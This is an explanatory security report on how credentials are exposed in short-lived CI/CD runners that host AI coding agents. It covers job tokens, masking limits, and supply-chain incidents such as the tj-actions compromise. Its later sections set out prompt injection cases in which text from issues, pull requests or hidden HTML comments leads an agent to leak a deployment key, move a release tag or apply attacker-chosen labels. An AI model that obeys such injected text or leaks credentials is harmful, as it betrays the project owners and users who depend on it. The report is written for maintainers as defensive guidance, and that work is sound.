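# Credential exposure in short-lived CI/CD build runners used by AI coding agents

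## Build runners, their credentials and the agents that work in them

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of automatically building, testing and releasing software as its code changes. Platforms such as GitHub Actions and GitLab CI/CD run each job on a machine or container called a runner. An ephemeral runner exists for only one job. Runners need credentials such as tokens for the code repository, keys for cloud accounts and passwords for package registries. AI coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out programming tasks, now run on the same runners.

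A project that runs a public website might accept contributions from anyone. A stranger opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits for a maintainer to accept it. This starts a job in which an agent reads the change and posts a review. The same job also uploads a preview of the site, so the runner holds the project's deployment key. That key is a production credential, meaning any key, password or token that can be used to change live systems, published packages or customer data. The stranger has no access to the key, but they wrote the text that the agent is reading, and the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the key. If something in that text leads the agent to find the key and paste it into a public review, the stranger can copy it from there.

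A workflow that starts through the ordinary `pull_request` event from a fork (the contributor's own copy of the repository) gets read-only permissions and no secrets, according to GitHub's documentation page *Compromised runners*. But the agent usually needs a secret to call its model provider, so maintainers who want an automatic review of every outside contribution have a reason to use another event, `pull_request_target`, which does supply secrets. In *GitInject*, a framework for testing attacks on live workflows, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) switched Google's Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so that it would work on pull requests from forks. They call `pull_request_target` "the natural configuration" for projects that want fully automated review.

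### One job, from trigger to shutdown

A workflow is an automation file in the repository, and a trigger is the repository event that starts it, such as a new issue or pull request. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a workflow runs. Each run creates one or more jobs, and each job carries out a fixed sequence of steps on one runner. A step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable piece of automation that often comes from someone else's repository.

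When the pull request arrives on the website project, GitHub finds a runner for the job. Before the first step, GitHub creates the job token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. A job token is the credential that a CI platform automatically issues to a job for access to the repository. GitHub limits the token to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes or when it reaches its maximum age, which is 6 hours on GitHub's own runners and 24 hours on a machine that the project hosts itself, even though a job there may run for up to five days.

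The first step checks out the code, which in this workflow includes the stranger's change. GitHub's *Secure use reference* tells maintainers not to do this in workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`. The second step installs the packages the site depends on.

Later steps need secrets, but the workflow file contains only their names. The platform fills in the values when the job runs, often as environment variables (named values that programs on the machine can look up) or as inputs to an action. This job receives the deployment key and the model key this way; the agent uses the model key to call its language model provider. In this job, both are static secrets, which stay valid until someone rotates or revokes them. A project can avoid storing some keys by using identity federation, in which a job exchanges a signed statement of its identity for a short-lived credential.

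In the agent step, the agent reads the change, runs the commands that the model selects and posts its review. A last step then uploads the preview. When the job ends, the job token expires and GitHub discards the machine. The deployment key and the model key remain valid because the runner had only copies of them.

Most of this evidence uses GitHub's terms, because Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attacks on GitHub Actions and repeated two of them on GitLab, and Wang and colleagues studied only GitHub. GitLab has an equivalent for nearly every term, as GitLab's *Migrate from GitHub Actions* and GitHub's guide to migrating from GitLab show.

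| GitHub Actions | GitLab CI/CD |
|---|---|
| workflow file under `.github/workflows/` | `.gitlab-ci.yml` |
| workflow run | pipeline |
| job | job, within a stage |
| step | entry under `script` |
| `runs-on` (selects the runner) | `tags` |
| `uses` (calls an action) | `include` (adds configuration from another file) |
| `on` (sets the trigger) | `rules` (conditions under which jobs run) |
| `pull_request` event | `merge_request_event` |
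| secret | masked and protected CI/CD variable |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | `CI_JOB_TOKEN` |

Some of these matches are loose. An action can be a whole program, whereas `include` brings in more configuration. Masking a GitLab variable hides it in job logs, and protecting it restricts it to pipelines for protected branches or tags. A project has to turn on both settings to keep the variable reasonably secret. Neither migration guide covers the job token. The job token row and the merge request event are based on *GitLab CI vs GitHub Actions*, a page of personal notes, which also says that the GitLab token needs an allowlist.

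### Who owns the machine and who cleans it

The job above ran on a platform-hosted ephemeral runner. GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for each of its hosted runners, except its single-CPU runners, which are containers on a shared virtual machine. Whatever a job leaves on the disk disappears with the machine. Files that a workflow saves on purpose, such as caches, can still reach later jobs.

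Many organisations host runners themselves, for instance to reach a private network. A self-hosted runner can also be ephemeral. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* explains that GitHub assigns a single job to a machine registered as ephemeral and then removes it from its list of runners, but the owner has to build the automation that wipes the machine. The owner is also responsible for wiping just-in-time runners, which are created through GitHub's API and also take at most one job. If the owner reuses the hardware without cleaning it, the next job may find what the last one left.

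A persistent self-hosted runner handles successive jobs on the same machine. GitHub warns in its reference page that untrusted code in a workflow can persistently compromise such a machine, so code from one pull request can remain there and steal the keys used by a later release job. If an organisation shares the runner among several repositories, a compromise spreads beyond the project where it began. The machine may also hold credentials that no workflow mentions, such as a private SSH key in a home directory, or have network access to a cloud metadata service, from which cloud machines can often fetch credentials. Removing the deployment key from the review workflow therefore gives little protection if the key is also stored on the machine's disk.

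Some owners try to fix this by destroying an ordinary self-hosted runner after each job. GitHub cautions that this may be less effective than intended, because nothing guarantees that the runner takes only one job before it is destroyed. Another job on the same machine can, for example, see secrets that a job passes as command-line arguments. GitHub says it can guarantee that a runner takes only one job if the runner is registered as ephemeral, so owners need to register it that way as well as destroy it afterward.

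### Why a runner is only semi-trusted

A build runner can fairly be called semi-trusted because the owner chose the workflow and gave the runner its credentials, but much of the code it runs comes from other people. Installing dependencies can run scripts from packages that nobody on the project has read. Third-party actions are programs from other repositories, and their owners can change them unless the workflow pins an exact version. On a pull request, the contributor may have written the build scripts and tests.

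GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows (its product for running agents inside Actions), states that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default. No internal boundary requires one component to prove that it may use another's credentials. Agent tokens and the keys for the agent's tools are stored in environment variables and configuration files that all processes on the virtual machine can read.

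GitHub treats this default as a deliberate choice, and it is reasonable for ordinary automation. Steps can build on each other's files and tools, they run fast, and maintainers can combine actions without configuring access between them. The default assumes that maintainers know what each step will do. GitHub says that agents break this assumption. It has a product to promote in saying so, but its description of the default is consistent with its older advice on third-party actions.

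GitHub's pages differ on what one compromised component can access. The reference page warns that a single compromised action would have access to all secrets configured on the repository. The page on compromised runners says that the platform scrubs from memory any secret the workflow does not reference, but that a determined attacker can harvest the job token and every secret it does reference. This second account describes a mechanism and is probably the better guide to a single job. Even on this account, an attacker could harvest the website project's deployment key, because the job references it to upload the preview.

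### What an agent adds to a script

A deterministic script runs commands that a maintainer wrote. A stranger's text can change those commands only through a flaw, such as a workflow that pastes a pull request title into a shell command when the title contains shell code. The well-known fix is to pass the title as a variable so that the shell treats it as data.

No such fix exists for an agent, because its task requires it to read the title as language. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker needs valid syntax to influence a script but only persuasive text to influence an agent. In this attack, called prompt injection, text in the material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The text can be an ordinary English sentence in an issue.

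An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. According to Microsoft, Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs the Claude model inside a runner, parses the GitHub event, fetches the text of the issue or pull request, builds the prompt and connects the tools. It then hands over to Anthropic's agent software, which drives the model.

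Distinguishing the model from the harness helps identify which is at fault when something goes wrong. Declining to follow an instruction in a pull request description is the model's behaviour, and a better model may do it more reliably. But the harness may load a project instruction file from a stranger's branch and present it to the model as the owner's orders. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the model then cannot tell the file from one the owner wrote. Making the model better at refusing instructions in pull request descriptions leaves this second channel open.

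An agent also chooses its own commands based on what it finds as it works. This makes its file access harder to predict than a script's, which a maintainer can read in advance to know roughly which files it will open. Limiting the agent's choices can block legitimate work. When Isbarov and colleagues restricted the agent's tools, one of their five ordinary review tasks failed because it legitimately needed a shell.

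The agent acts with the job's authority. Wang and colleagues write that an agent may inherit access to the workspace, the job token's permissions and any external credentials the workflow supplies. A repository that accepts writes from the job token cannot distinguish a maintainer's script from a misled agent. A review-only instruction in the prompt does not remove any of the token's permissions. The effective limits are those in the job's settings and in the harness, provided that instructions to the agent cannot override them.

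### What the agents do, and how many there are

The usual tasks for these agents are reviewing pull requests, sorting and labelling new issues, fixing failing tests, maintaining documentation and helping with releases, and they require quite different amounts of authority. A labelling agent has to read an issue and return a few words. Wang and colleagues show a simplified example from the repository of OpenAI's Codex agent, in which one job passes an issue's title and body to the agent and a second job applies the labels it returns. An agent that repairs tests has to run code and, to save the repair, write to a branch. Release work brings an agent nearest to the publishing keys. If a project uses the same job settings for all these tasks, the labelling agent gets far more authority than it needs.

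Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts are only a rough guide to the scale of use, because one repository can have several such files, some may never run, and the search misses workflows that start an agent from the command line.

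Wang and colleagues instead searched for workflows that reference any of about a thousand AI-assisted actions, and collected 13,392 from 10,792 repositories. They call these workflows agentic, but that label may be too broad. Of the 1,033 actions they classified, only 160 had an agent that could operate tools, while 572 merely used a language model and 301 did not use one. The two totals measure different things, but by either count the practice is well past the experimental stage. It would be more useful to know how many projects are like the one with the website, where the agent's job also holds a production credential, but neither total measures that.

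## Listing what a runner holds and how long a stolen copy works

A maintainer can find out which of a project's jobs hold a production credential by making an inventory with one row for each credential a job can reach. Each row records who issued the credential, what it can do, where a process on the runner can read it, when it expires and who can revoke it.

### Making the inventory

The inventory starts with the workflow file, which names every secret the job references and may set the job token's permissions. If it sets none, a repository or organisation default applies, so the file may not show what the token can do. The log of a finished run is more reliable. In *CodeQLEAKED*, the security firm Praetorian's account of research on GitHub's own code scanner, the researcher read a token's actual permissions from the setup step in the log. The job token belongs in the inventory even if the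 workflow never mentions it, because actions can fetch it themselves, according to GitHub's *Secure use*.

Next, the maintainer checks the workflow's actions. GitHub recommends reading their source code to check that they do not print secrets or send them to unexpected hosts. Cloud login actions need particular attention because they create credentials that the workflow file does not name. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that self-hosted machines may cache credentials, so on those machines the maintainer also has to look outside the workflow. Last, the maintainer has to check with each issuer what a secret can do and when it stops working, because the CI platform usually stores only the secret's name and value.

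The first three rows below describe the website project. The other three apply to projects that log in to a cloud account or host their own runners.

| Credential | Issuer | What it can do | Where a process can read it | When it expires | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | GitHub | Act on this repository within the job's permissions | Runner program's memory; the file that the checkout step saves; the environment, if a step puts it there | End of the job, or 6 hours on a hosted runner | GitHub, automatically, when the job ends |
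| Model key | Model provider | Run up charges on the project's account | Environment of the agent step; runner program's memory | When someone rotates it | The project's administrator at the provider |
| Deployment key | Hosting company | Replace the live site | Environment of the upload step; runner program's memory | When someone rotates it | Owner of the hosting account |
| Cloud session credentials | Cloud provider | Whatever the assigned role permits | Environment variables or a file left by the login step | Typically 15 minutes to 1 hour after issue | Cloud administrator |
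| Identity token | GitHub | Obtain cloud session credentials | An endpoint that any step in a permitted job can call | Soon after issue, but a step can request another | Cloud administrator, by withdrawing trust in the job |
| Machine's own cloud role | Cloud provider | Whatever the role permits | Metadata service | Soon after issue, but the service supplies new copies | Cloud administrator |

The third column should record everything a credential can do, which may be far more than the workflow needs. Suppose a job has to fetch code from one other private repository. A deploy key, which is an SSH key for a single repository, can do this and little else. A classic personal access token also works, but GitHub warns that it gives access to every repository in the organisations its owner can access, as well as the owner's personal repositories. GitHub tells maintainers never to use one in a workflow.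 It ranks the job token first, followed by deploy keys, tokens for a GitHub App (an integration installed on selected repositories), finer-grained personal tokens and, last, SSH keys from a personal account.

If a stolen job token has permission to start workflows, a thief may also be able to use it to launch a second job, which may hold secrets that the first one lacked. GitHub normally stops changes made with the token from starting another workflow, to prevent endless loops, but it makes exceptions for the `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events.

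According to GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured there. A contractor given write access to fix documentation can therefore also obtain the deployment key.

### Where a process can read a credential

Environment variables are the most exposed location, because a program normally passes a copy of its variables to any program it starts. A key that the workflow sets for the agent step therefore reaches the harness and, unless the harness removes it, every command the agent runs. Inserting the secret directly into the text of a command instead is no safer, because the runner writes the finished script, including the secret, to disk.

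A harness can remove sensitive variables before it runs the agent's commands, but it may still keep them in its own environment, since it needs the model key to call the provider. Linux exposes each running process's environment as a file under `/proc`, and by default a process can usually read these files for other processes under the same user account. Robert (2026), in *Megalodon*, lists reading them among the ways to take a credential from a job. Removing variables from the agent's commands therefore works only if a sandbox also hides the harness process. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, sandboxes hid some environment variables from the agent.

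The runner program has a copy of the job's secrets. On GitHub this program is `Runner.Worker`. StepSecurity, a firm that monitors build runners, describes it as the component that holds all CI/CD secrets during a run. The program needs the secrets so that it can pass them to the steps and mask them in the log. On Linux, a process with enough privilege can read another process's memory. In the website project, a maintainer might pass the deployment key only to the final upload step. That keeps the key out of the agent's environment, but an agent with enough privilege could still read it from the runner program's memory. Moving the upload to another job on another machine prevents this.

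By default, the checkout step also saves the job token so that later steps can run Git commands without logging in again, and it deletes the saved copy when the job ends. Older versions wrote the token into `.git/config`, a settings file in the checked-out repository, where Isbarov and colleagues found that an agent could read it. GitHub (2025) changed this on 3 November. According to GitHub's *Checkout v7* (2026), every version since v6 stores the credential in a separate file in the runner's temporary directory. The code in GitHub's *Persist creds to a separate file* shows that `.git/config` now contains only a pointer to that file.

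Moving the token out of the repository folder makes some accidents less likely, such as publishing it with a copy of the folder. It does much less against an agent that can run commands. The agent can follow the pointer to the token's new file, and it may not even need to read the file, because Git commands that need the token still work without any change to the workflow. A maintainer can stop the checkout step from saving the token. The inventory should record the version of the checkout step, because v4 and v5 save the token in the repository folder. It should also record whether the workflow gives the step a personal access token or an SSH key instead, since the step saves those too and they remain valid after the job.

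Version 7 also blocks checkout of a fork's code under `pull_request_target` by default. The website project's workflow would now stop at its first step unless a maintainer had overridden the block or kept an older version.

Cloud login steps usually leave credentials where other tools can find them. Robert notes that Amazon's login action exports temporary credentials as environment variables by default, so later steps can read them. Other tools write a credentials file, or a `kubeconfig` file for controlling a server cluster. If a login step runs before the agent step, the agent therefore gets access to a cloud session, even if only the upload step needs one.

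A job may also be able to obtain credentials it does not yet hold. If the workflow grants the `id-token: write` permission, any step in the job can request a signed identity token from GitHub's endpoint and try to exchange it for cloud credentials, which can take only moments. A search of the disk and environment before the login step would find no cloud key, so the inventory has to list the permission itself. Robert often finds in audits that maintainers have granted it to the whole workflow, and so to every job, including those that never contact a cloud.

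Software on a self-hosted cloud machine can also request credentials for the machine's role from the metadata service. The service typically identifies only the machine, so it cannot tell a deployment tool from an agent. No secret appears in the workflow or on the disk, so the owner has to look up the role in the cloud account and check whether processes on the runner can reach the metadata service.

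### Why masking does not control access

GitHub replaces secrets with asterisks when they appear in a job's log. This protects against accidents, such as a tool including a password in an error message. But masking happens only after a process has read the secret and output it. It also applies only to the log, so it doesn't stop an agent from posting a key in a review comment or sending it to an outside server.

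Masking misses a good deal even within the log. The runner can mask only the secrets used in the current job, and it relies largely on exact matches. GitHub advises against storing structured data, such as a block of JSON, as one secret, because a tool may print a single field that the runner will not match. A job can also create a new secret from an old one, such as by signing a login token with a private key, and the runner will not mask the new value unless the workflow registers it. An older edition of GitHub's guidance says that masking also covers common encodings such as Base64. Encoding a value twice or printing it in pieces can still get it past the filter, and GitHub describes masking as "not a true security boundary".

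A maintainer can check for accidental leaks by running the workflow with valid and invalid inputs and reading the logs, since failing commands often print more than successful ones. If a secret has appeared unmasked, GitHub advises deleting the log and rotating the secret. Deleting the log alone does not stop a copied secret from working.

### The tj-actions/changed-files compromise

In March 2025 an attacker exposed secrets from the memory of build runners at many unrelated projects. The attack used no AI agent, but an agent with enough privilege could read the same memory. The attacker worked through `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files changed in a pull request or commit. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

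The attacker first gained write access to `reviewdog/action-setup`, an action that one of the tj-actions project's own tools depended on, and pointed the action's version tags to malicious code. When an automated job in the `changed-files` repository ran that tool, the code leaked the job's secrets, including a personal access token belonging to the project's bot account.

The attacker used the bot's token to add a malicious commit to `changed-files`. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), a message sent to a security mailing list the next day, gives the time as 16:57:45 UTC on 14 March and reports that all 361 tagged versions received the commit. A tag is a movable label, so any workflow that called the action by tag ran the new code without a change to its own files. The code copied secrets from the runner program's memory, encoded them twice in Base64 to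 get past the masking, and printed them in the job's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens (which can publish JavaScript packages) and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. It gives version 46.0.1 of the action as the fixed release.

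Unit 42 found that the attacker had targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase earlier. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, less than two hours before the wider attack, the attacker obtained a GitHub token with write access to Coinbase's public `agentkit` repository. The workflow that leaked the token ran with every available write permission. A Coinbase maintainer removed the workflow after a security report, and Unit 42 says the attacker could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. Unit 42 later dated the start of the whole campaign to November 2024.

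Far fewer projects leaked secrets than used the action. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, looked at about 14,000 repositories whose workflow files had mentioned the action in the previous six months. It found 1,104 workflow runs during the attack, of which 276 showed signs of the malicious code. The security firm Endor Labs separately counted 218 repositories that leaked secrets, according to SecurityWeek. These figures may be low, since GitGuardian also found that maintainers had already, and rightly, deleted the logs of 256 runs in 237 repositories, which removed the evidence.

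GitGuardian counted 603 exposed secrets, and 466 of them (77%) were job tokens that expired with their jobs. The rest included keys for Amazon's cloud, Docker Hub credentials and personal access tokens. When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could verify only 1% as still valid. That is about six secrets, far fewer than the 137 that were not job tokens. Quick rotation probably explains part of the difference, as GitGuardian believes. But some of the unverified secrets may still work, since some kinds are hard to test from outside.

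### Short life against a fast thief

The compromise is only limited evidence that short-lived credentials protect a project. Most of what leaked was useless within minutes, but the attacker used a slow method of collection. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in SC Magazine UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, explains that an attacker has to use a leaked job token while the workflow is still running. GitGuardian reasons that an attacker who prints secrets in the logs of hundreds of projects probably cannot gather them quickly enough to use the job tokens. An attacker who sends the token straight to their own server avoids this delay. GitHub says that such a server can use the token automatically, in fractions of a second.

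A Praetorian test showed that an attacker can use a stolen job token within seconds. In January 2025, a Praetorian researcher found that a test workflow for CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, was publishing a job token in a debug artifact, a file that a job uploads for later use. The artifact became available about one second before the job ended, and the token worked for roughly one second after the job ended. The researcher wrote a program that waited for the workflow, downloaded the artifact and extracted the token. When the workflow ran about two hours later, the program created a branch, added an empty file to it and attached a tag before the token expired.

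The branch and the tag remained after the token expired. Projects that use CodeQL's default setup run whatever code the scanner's `v3` tag points to, and according to Praetorian, an attacker could have moved that tag to malicious code. GitHub disabled the workflow about three hours after receiving the report and found no evidence of compromise.

Two seconds was enough here only because the token had write permissions and the upload system made the file available before the job finished. With read-only permissions, the same theft from a public repository would have given the thief very little. Limiting the job token's permissions therefore protects the project even when the thief is fast enough.

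Cloud session credentials give a thief more time because they typically expire 15 minutes to an hour after issue, and destroying the runner does not normally end them early. If an 8-minute job receives a one-hour credential at the start, a stolen copy can work for up to 52 minutes after the runner is destroyed. Robert had long told teams just to replace stored cloud keys with temporary ones, but he revised that advice after the attacks of May 2026. In one of them, Megalodon, attackers added malicious workflows to 5,561 repositories and collected credentials from the runners. He still recommends temporary credentials, but thinks 15 minutes is plenty of time for an attacker with automated tools.

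### What destroying the runner removes

Destroying the machine removes any malicious software or forgotten credentials file that a job left on its disk. But the machine usually had internet access while it ran. GitHub acknowledged in its March 2026 security roadmap that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound connections, and added that runners "shouldn't be treated as disposable black boxes".

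Stored keys are the most important thing on a runner that still works after the machine shuts down. One example is the bot's token in the tj-actions case. Another is the credentials taken in a later attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to Endor Labs' *GitHub Actions security lessons from Trivy*, investigators linked credentials from Trivy's build runners to the later compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models.

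Artifacts can preserve a secret long after the job ends. GitHub keeps them for up to 90 days by default, and anyone who can read the repository can download them. Palo Alto Networks' *ArtiPACKED* describes how super-linter, a tool that checks code style, could write environment variables to a log file that projects often uploaded as an artifact. NVD's *CVE-2025-24362 Detail*, the US government's record of the similar CodeQL leak, says that debug artifacts from failed scans could contain any secret in the workflow's environment. An artifact can expose a static secret for weeks, but a job token in the same file has usually expired by the time anyone opens it.

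Caches store downloaded packages so that later jobs run faster, but they can also carry malicious code from one runner to another. Praetorian explains that a job on the main branch can write cache entries that the whole repository will use. If an attacker controls that job, a later job may load the altered files onto a new runner and expose its secrets to the attacker's code. Wiping the first runner does not prevent this, so the inventory should note which jobs write to a cache and which jobs with secrets read from one.

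Commits and logs also remain after the run ends. If an agent writes a key into a commit, deleting the file in the next commit leaves the key in the repository's history. For the same reason, the response to a theft continues after the run. StepSecurity's *Triaging Runner.Worker Memory Read* advises treating an unexplained read of the runner program's memory as a confirmed compromise and rotating every secret that the affected workflows could access. A team that keeps a current inventory already has a list of those secrets.

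### An invented example of exposure

In a hypothetical project, an agent runs 300 times a month for 8 minutes each time and can read a deployment key throughout each run. The key is exposed for 300 × 8 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, a month. If the runs never overlap, that is less than 6% of a 30-day month.

The project rotates the key every 90 days, so a stolen copy can work for almost 90 days or almost no time, depending on when in the cycle it is taken. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the copy works for 90 ÷ 2 = 45 days on average. A stolen copy of a token that expires after one hour works for at most one hour. If each run receives a new token at the start and the theft happens at a random moment in the 8-minute run, the copy works for 60 − 4 = 56 minutes on average, while the copied key lasts more than a thousand times as long.

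These figures assume that nobody revokes the key early and that rotation disables the old key at once. Some teams temporarily keep both the old and new keys valid to avoid an outage, which gives a thief longer to use the old one. The figures also assume a single theft. If the attacker can return, for example through a poisoned cache, they can steal the new key or a new one-hour token from the next run, so rotation and short expiry achieve little until someone blocks that access.

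Switching to the one-hour token shortens the time a stolen copy works, but exposure stays at 40 hours a month because each run still exposes a working credential. Theft is no less likely, and a thief who needs two seconds will still succeed. Cutting runs to 4 minutes halves the exposure to 20 hours a month, but a stolen key still works for 45 days on average.

Early revocation shortens the time a stolen copy works more than faster rotation does. Suppose the owner always discovers a theft and revokes the key after *d* days, unless the regular rotation comes first. With a rotation period of *T* days, and *d* no longer than *T*, a stolen copy works on average for *d* − *d*²/(2*T*) days. If the owner revokes the key after a week and rotates every 90 days, the average is 7 − 49/180, or about 6.7 days. Rotating every 30 days with no early revocation gives an average of 15 days. To match the one-hour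 token, the owner would have to notice each theft and revoke the key within about an hour.

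## Finding out who can steer the agent

The credential inventory lists what an attacker could steal from an agent's job, but not who can write the text the agent reads. In a public project, many more people can write that text than can push code.

For each workflow that runs an agent, a maintainer can list the triggers, the people who can fire each one, the text that reaches the prompt and the secrets present in the job. The inventory already lists the secrets, but finding the rest takes some investigation.

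### Triggers, people and text

The workflow file lists its triggers under `on`. Each trigger needs its own row, because the same agent step can have access to secrets under one trigger but not another.

In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, comment on it or open a pull request from a fork. According to GitHub (2026), every user with write access can start workflows by default, but owners can now restrict which users and events can start them. Anyone who steals a collaborator's token can start them too. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens to plant more than 13,500 branches, each with a workflow that prints the repository's secrets. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them.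 It does not do this in private repositories, where the planted workflows ran.

Finding all the text that reaches the agent takes longest. Some of it is visible in the workflow file, where the prompt has placeholders for an issue's title or body. The harness may add text that the file doesn't mention. For example, the Claude Code Action fetches an issue's text itself. The agent may also read files in the checkout, earlier comments, test logs and web pages. Maintainers should check the raw text as well as the rendered page, because a browser hides HTML comments but the model receives them. Microsoft found an issue whose author had put instructions in such a comment.

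It can be hard to tell from a workflow file whether a condition meant to keep outsiders from starting the workflow works. Isbarov and colleagues tried an attack on an agent that repairs failing tests. A contributor's test printed instructions into the log, and the agent then moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never ran from a fork because it checked a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. A maintainer should therefore test each trigger from a second account that has no access to the repository.

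### How the triggers differ

The table follows GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, except for the two issue rows, which are based mainly on cynarski.dev's *Triggers and Privilege*, a copy of publicly shared notes.

| Trigger | Who can start it | Text the agent may read | Job token | Stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone, sometimes after a maintainer's approval | Title, description, changed files | Read-only | Withheld |
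| `pull_request` from a branch in the same repository | People with write access | The same, written by collaborators | Can have write access | Available |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who opens or updates a pull request | Title and description, plus changed files if the job fetches them | Can have write access | Available |
| `issues` | Anyone who can open an issue | Title and body | Can have write access | Available |
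| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment on an issue or pull request | The comment and the discussion around it | Can have write access | Available |
| `workflow_run` | Another workflow, which an outsider may have started | Logs and files from the other workflow | Can have write access | Available |

Under `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, so a stranger can rewrite the job. GitHub therefore withholds secrets from forks and makes the job token read-only. These limits made it very difficult for workflows to label or comment on outside pull requests, which GitHub (2021) gives as its reason for adding `pull_request_target`. This event takes the workflow file and the default checkout from the project's default branch. GitHub considers it safe to supply secrets to this event because the fork's code doesn't run unless the workflow's author fetches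 and runs it. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this mistake a pwn request.

Some protections that maintainers might count on do not apply to `pull_request_target`. RunsOn, a vendor of build runners, points out that approval settings for forks have no effect on it, so a first-time contributor can start the job immediately. Secrets stored in an environment, a named deployment target with its own access rules, may be exposed too. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the platform checks those rules against the default branch when this event starts the job, so a rule that allows only the default branch also allows a run started by a stranger's pull request.

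GitHub made the `pull_request_target` event harder to misuse in 2026. Version 7 of the checkout step introduced a block on checking out a fork's code, which now also covers updated releases of older supported versions and some `workflow_run` jobs, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. From 2 December, public repositories will also refuse the event unless their owners have explicitly allowed it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). GitHub had first planned this for 2 November. The policy doesn't cover private repositories or the `issues` and `issue_comment` events. Projects that want automatic review of outside contributions will presumably allow the event again, but they will have to do so deliberately.

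### Why withholding secrets from forks is not enough

The fork rule protects secrets from a stranger's code, but an agent can do harm without running that code. GitHub tells maintainers who use `pull_request_target` to make sure that fork code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". An agent that only reads the code meets this condition but can still be open to prompt injection, and under `pull_request_target` it may hold a writable token.

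The rule also doesn't apply to issues and comments, because they don't involve a fork. A job that starts when someone opens an issue gets the project's secrets no matter who opened it.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that agents weaken the boundary even under `pull_request`, allowing job token theft and misleading reviews. This may not hold for every fork, because the fork rule would leave many agents unable to start or post a review. Their results from running the Claude and Codex workflows under `pull_request` probably apply best to branches in the same repository, or to projects that supply the model key some other way.

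A misleading review can do harm even if the agent has no access to secrets. If maintainers merge a stranger's harmful change because the agent approved it, the code becomes part of the default branch, and later jobs run it with whatever credentials they hold.

### From an issue to an action

Wang and colleagues use the term "agentic workflow injection" for when text from an issue, pull request or comment reaches an agent and changes what the agent or the rest of the workflow does. They divide it into two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that can use tools and may steer how it uses them. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer, which an ordinary script then acts on.

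The two-job issue labeller from OpenAI's Codex repository contains both. Its first job, `get-labels`, pastes the issue's title and body into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instruction to choose labels. The Codex Action has a setting that limits who may run the agent, but this workflow set it to allow everyone. Codex's final message becomes the job's output, and the second job, `apply-labels`, reads the labels from that output.

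If Codex treats part of the issue as an instruction, the issue's author may be able to steer whatever tools Codex has in `get-labels` (the prompt-to-agent route). The author may also get Codex to return labels the author chose, which `apply-labels` will attach with its own token. This prompt-to-script route would exist even if Codex had no tools.

Wrong labels do little damage, but the same design can cause more harm when the script uses more of the model's answer without checking it. Google's published example for sorting issues checked the labels that Gemini returned but not the issue number, so one malicious issue could change the labels on another. A GitHub template for summarising issues inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so an answer with a quotation mark in the right place could run as code in a step that held the job token. GitHub corrected the template in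 late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the older version. Putting the agent and the write access in separate jobs protects the project only if the job with write access checks what it receives.

### How many workflows are exposed

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to search for these flows. The program traces data through a workflow without running it. It starts from fields that an outsider can write, such as an issue's body, and follows them into prompts. It assumes that anything in a prompt may influence the model's answer, and follows that answer into later scripts. It then discards any path that a working access check blocks.

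TaintAWI flagged 519 of the 13,392 workflows in the study. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of all the workflows. They called a workflow exploitable if they could trace an open path under the study's assumptions, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack on the live project. In 24 of the 26 responses that had arrived, maintainers accepted or fixed the problem.

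The typical workflow passed text from an issue to a model rather than to an agent with a shell. Issue text was the source in 429 of the 496 cases, and 393 used `ai-inference`, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The prompt-to-script pattern appeared in 419 cases and prompt-to-agent in 103, including 26 that had both. GitHub's new default for `pull_request_target` would not help with most of these cases, because they start from issues.

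Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions in the study let a workflow's author control explicitly who may call them. This makes the gap look bigger than it is in practice, since many of those actions use no language model and the two most popular coding agents, the Claude Code Action and the Codex Action, are among the 21. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives a rough idea of whether such a control helps:

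| Action | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share | Caller control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
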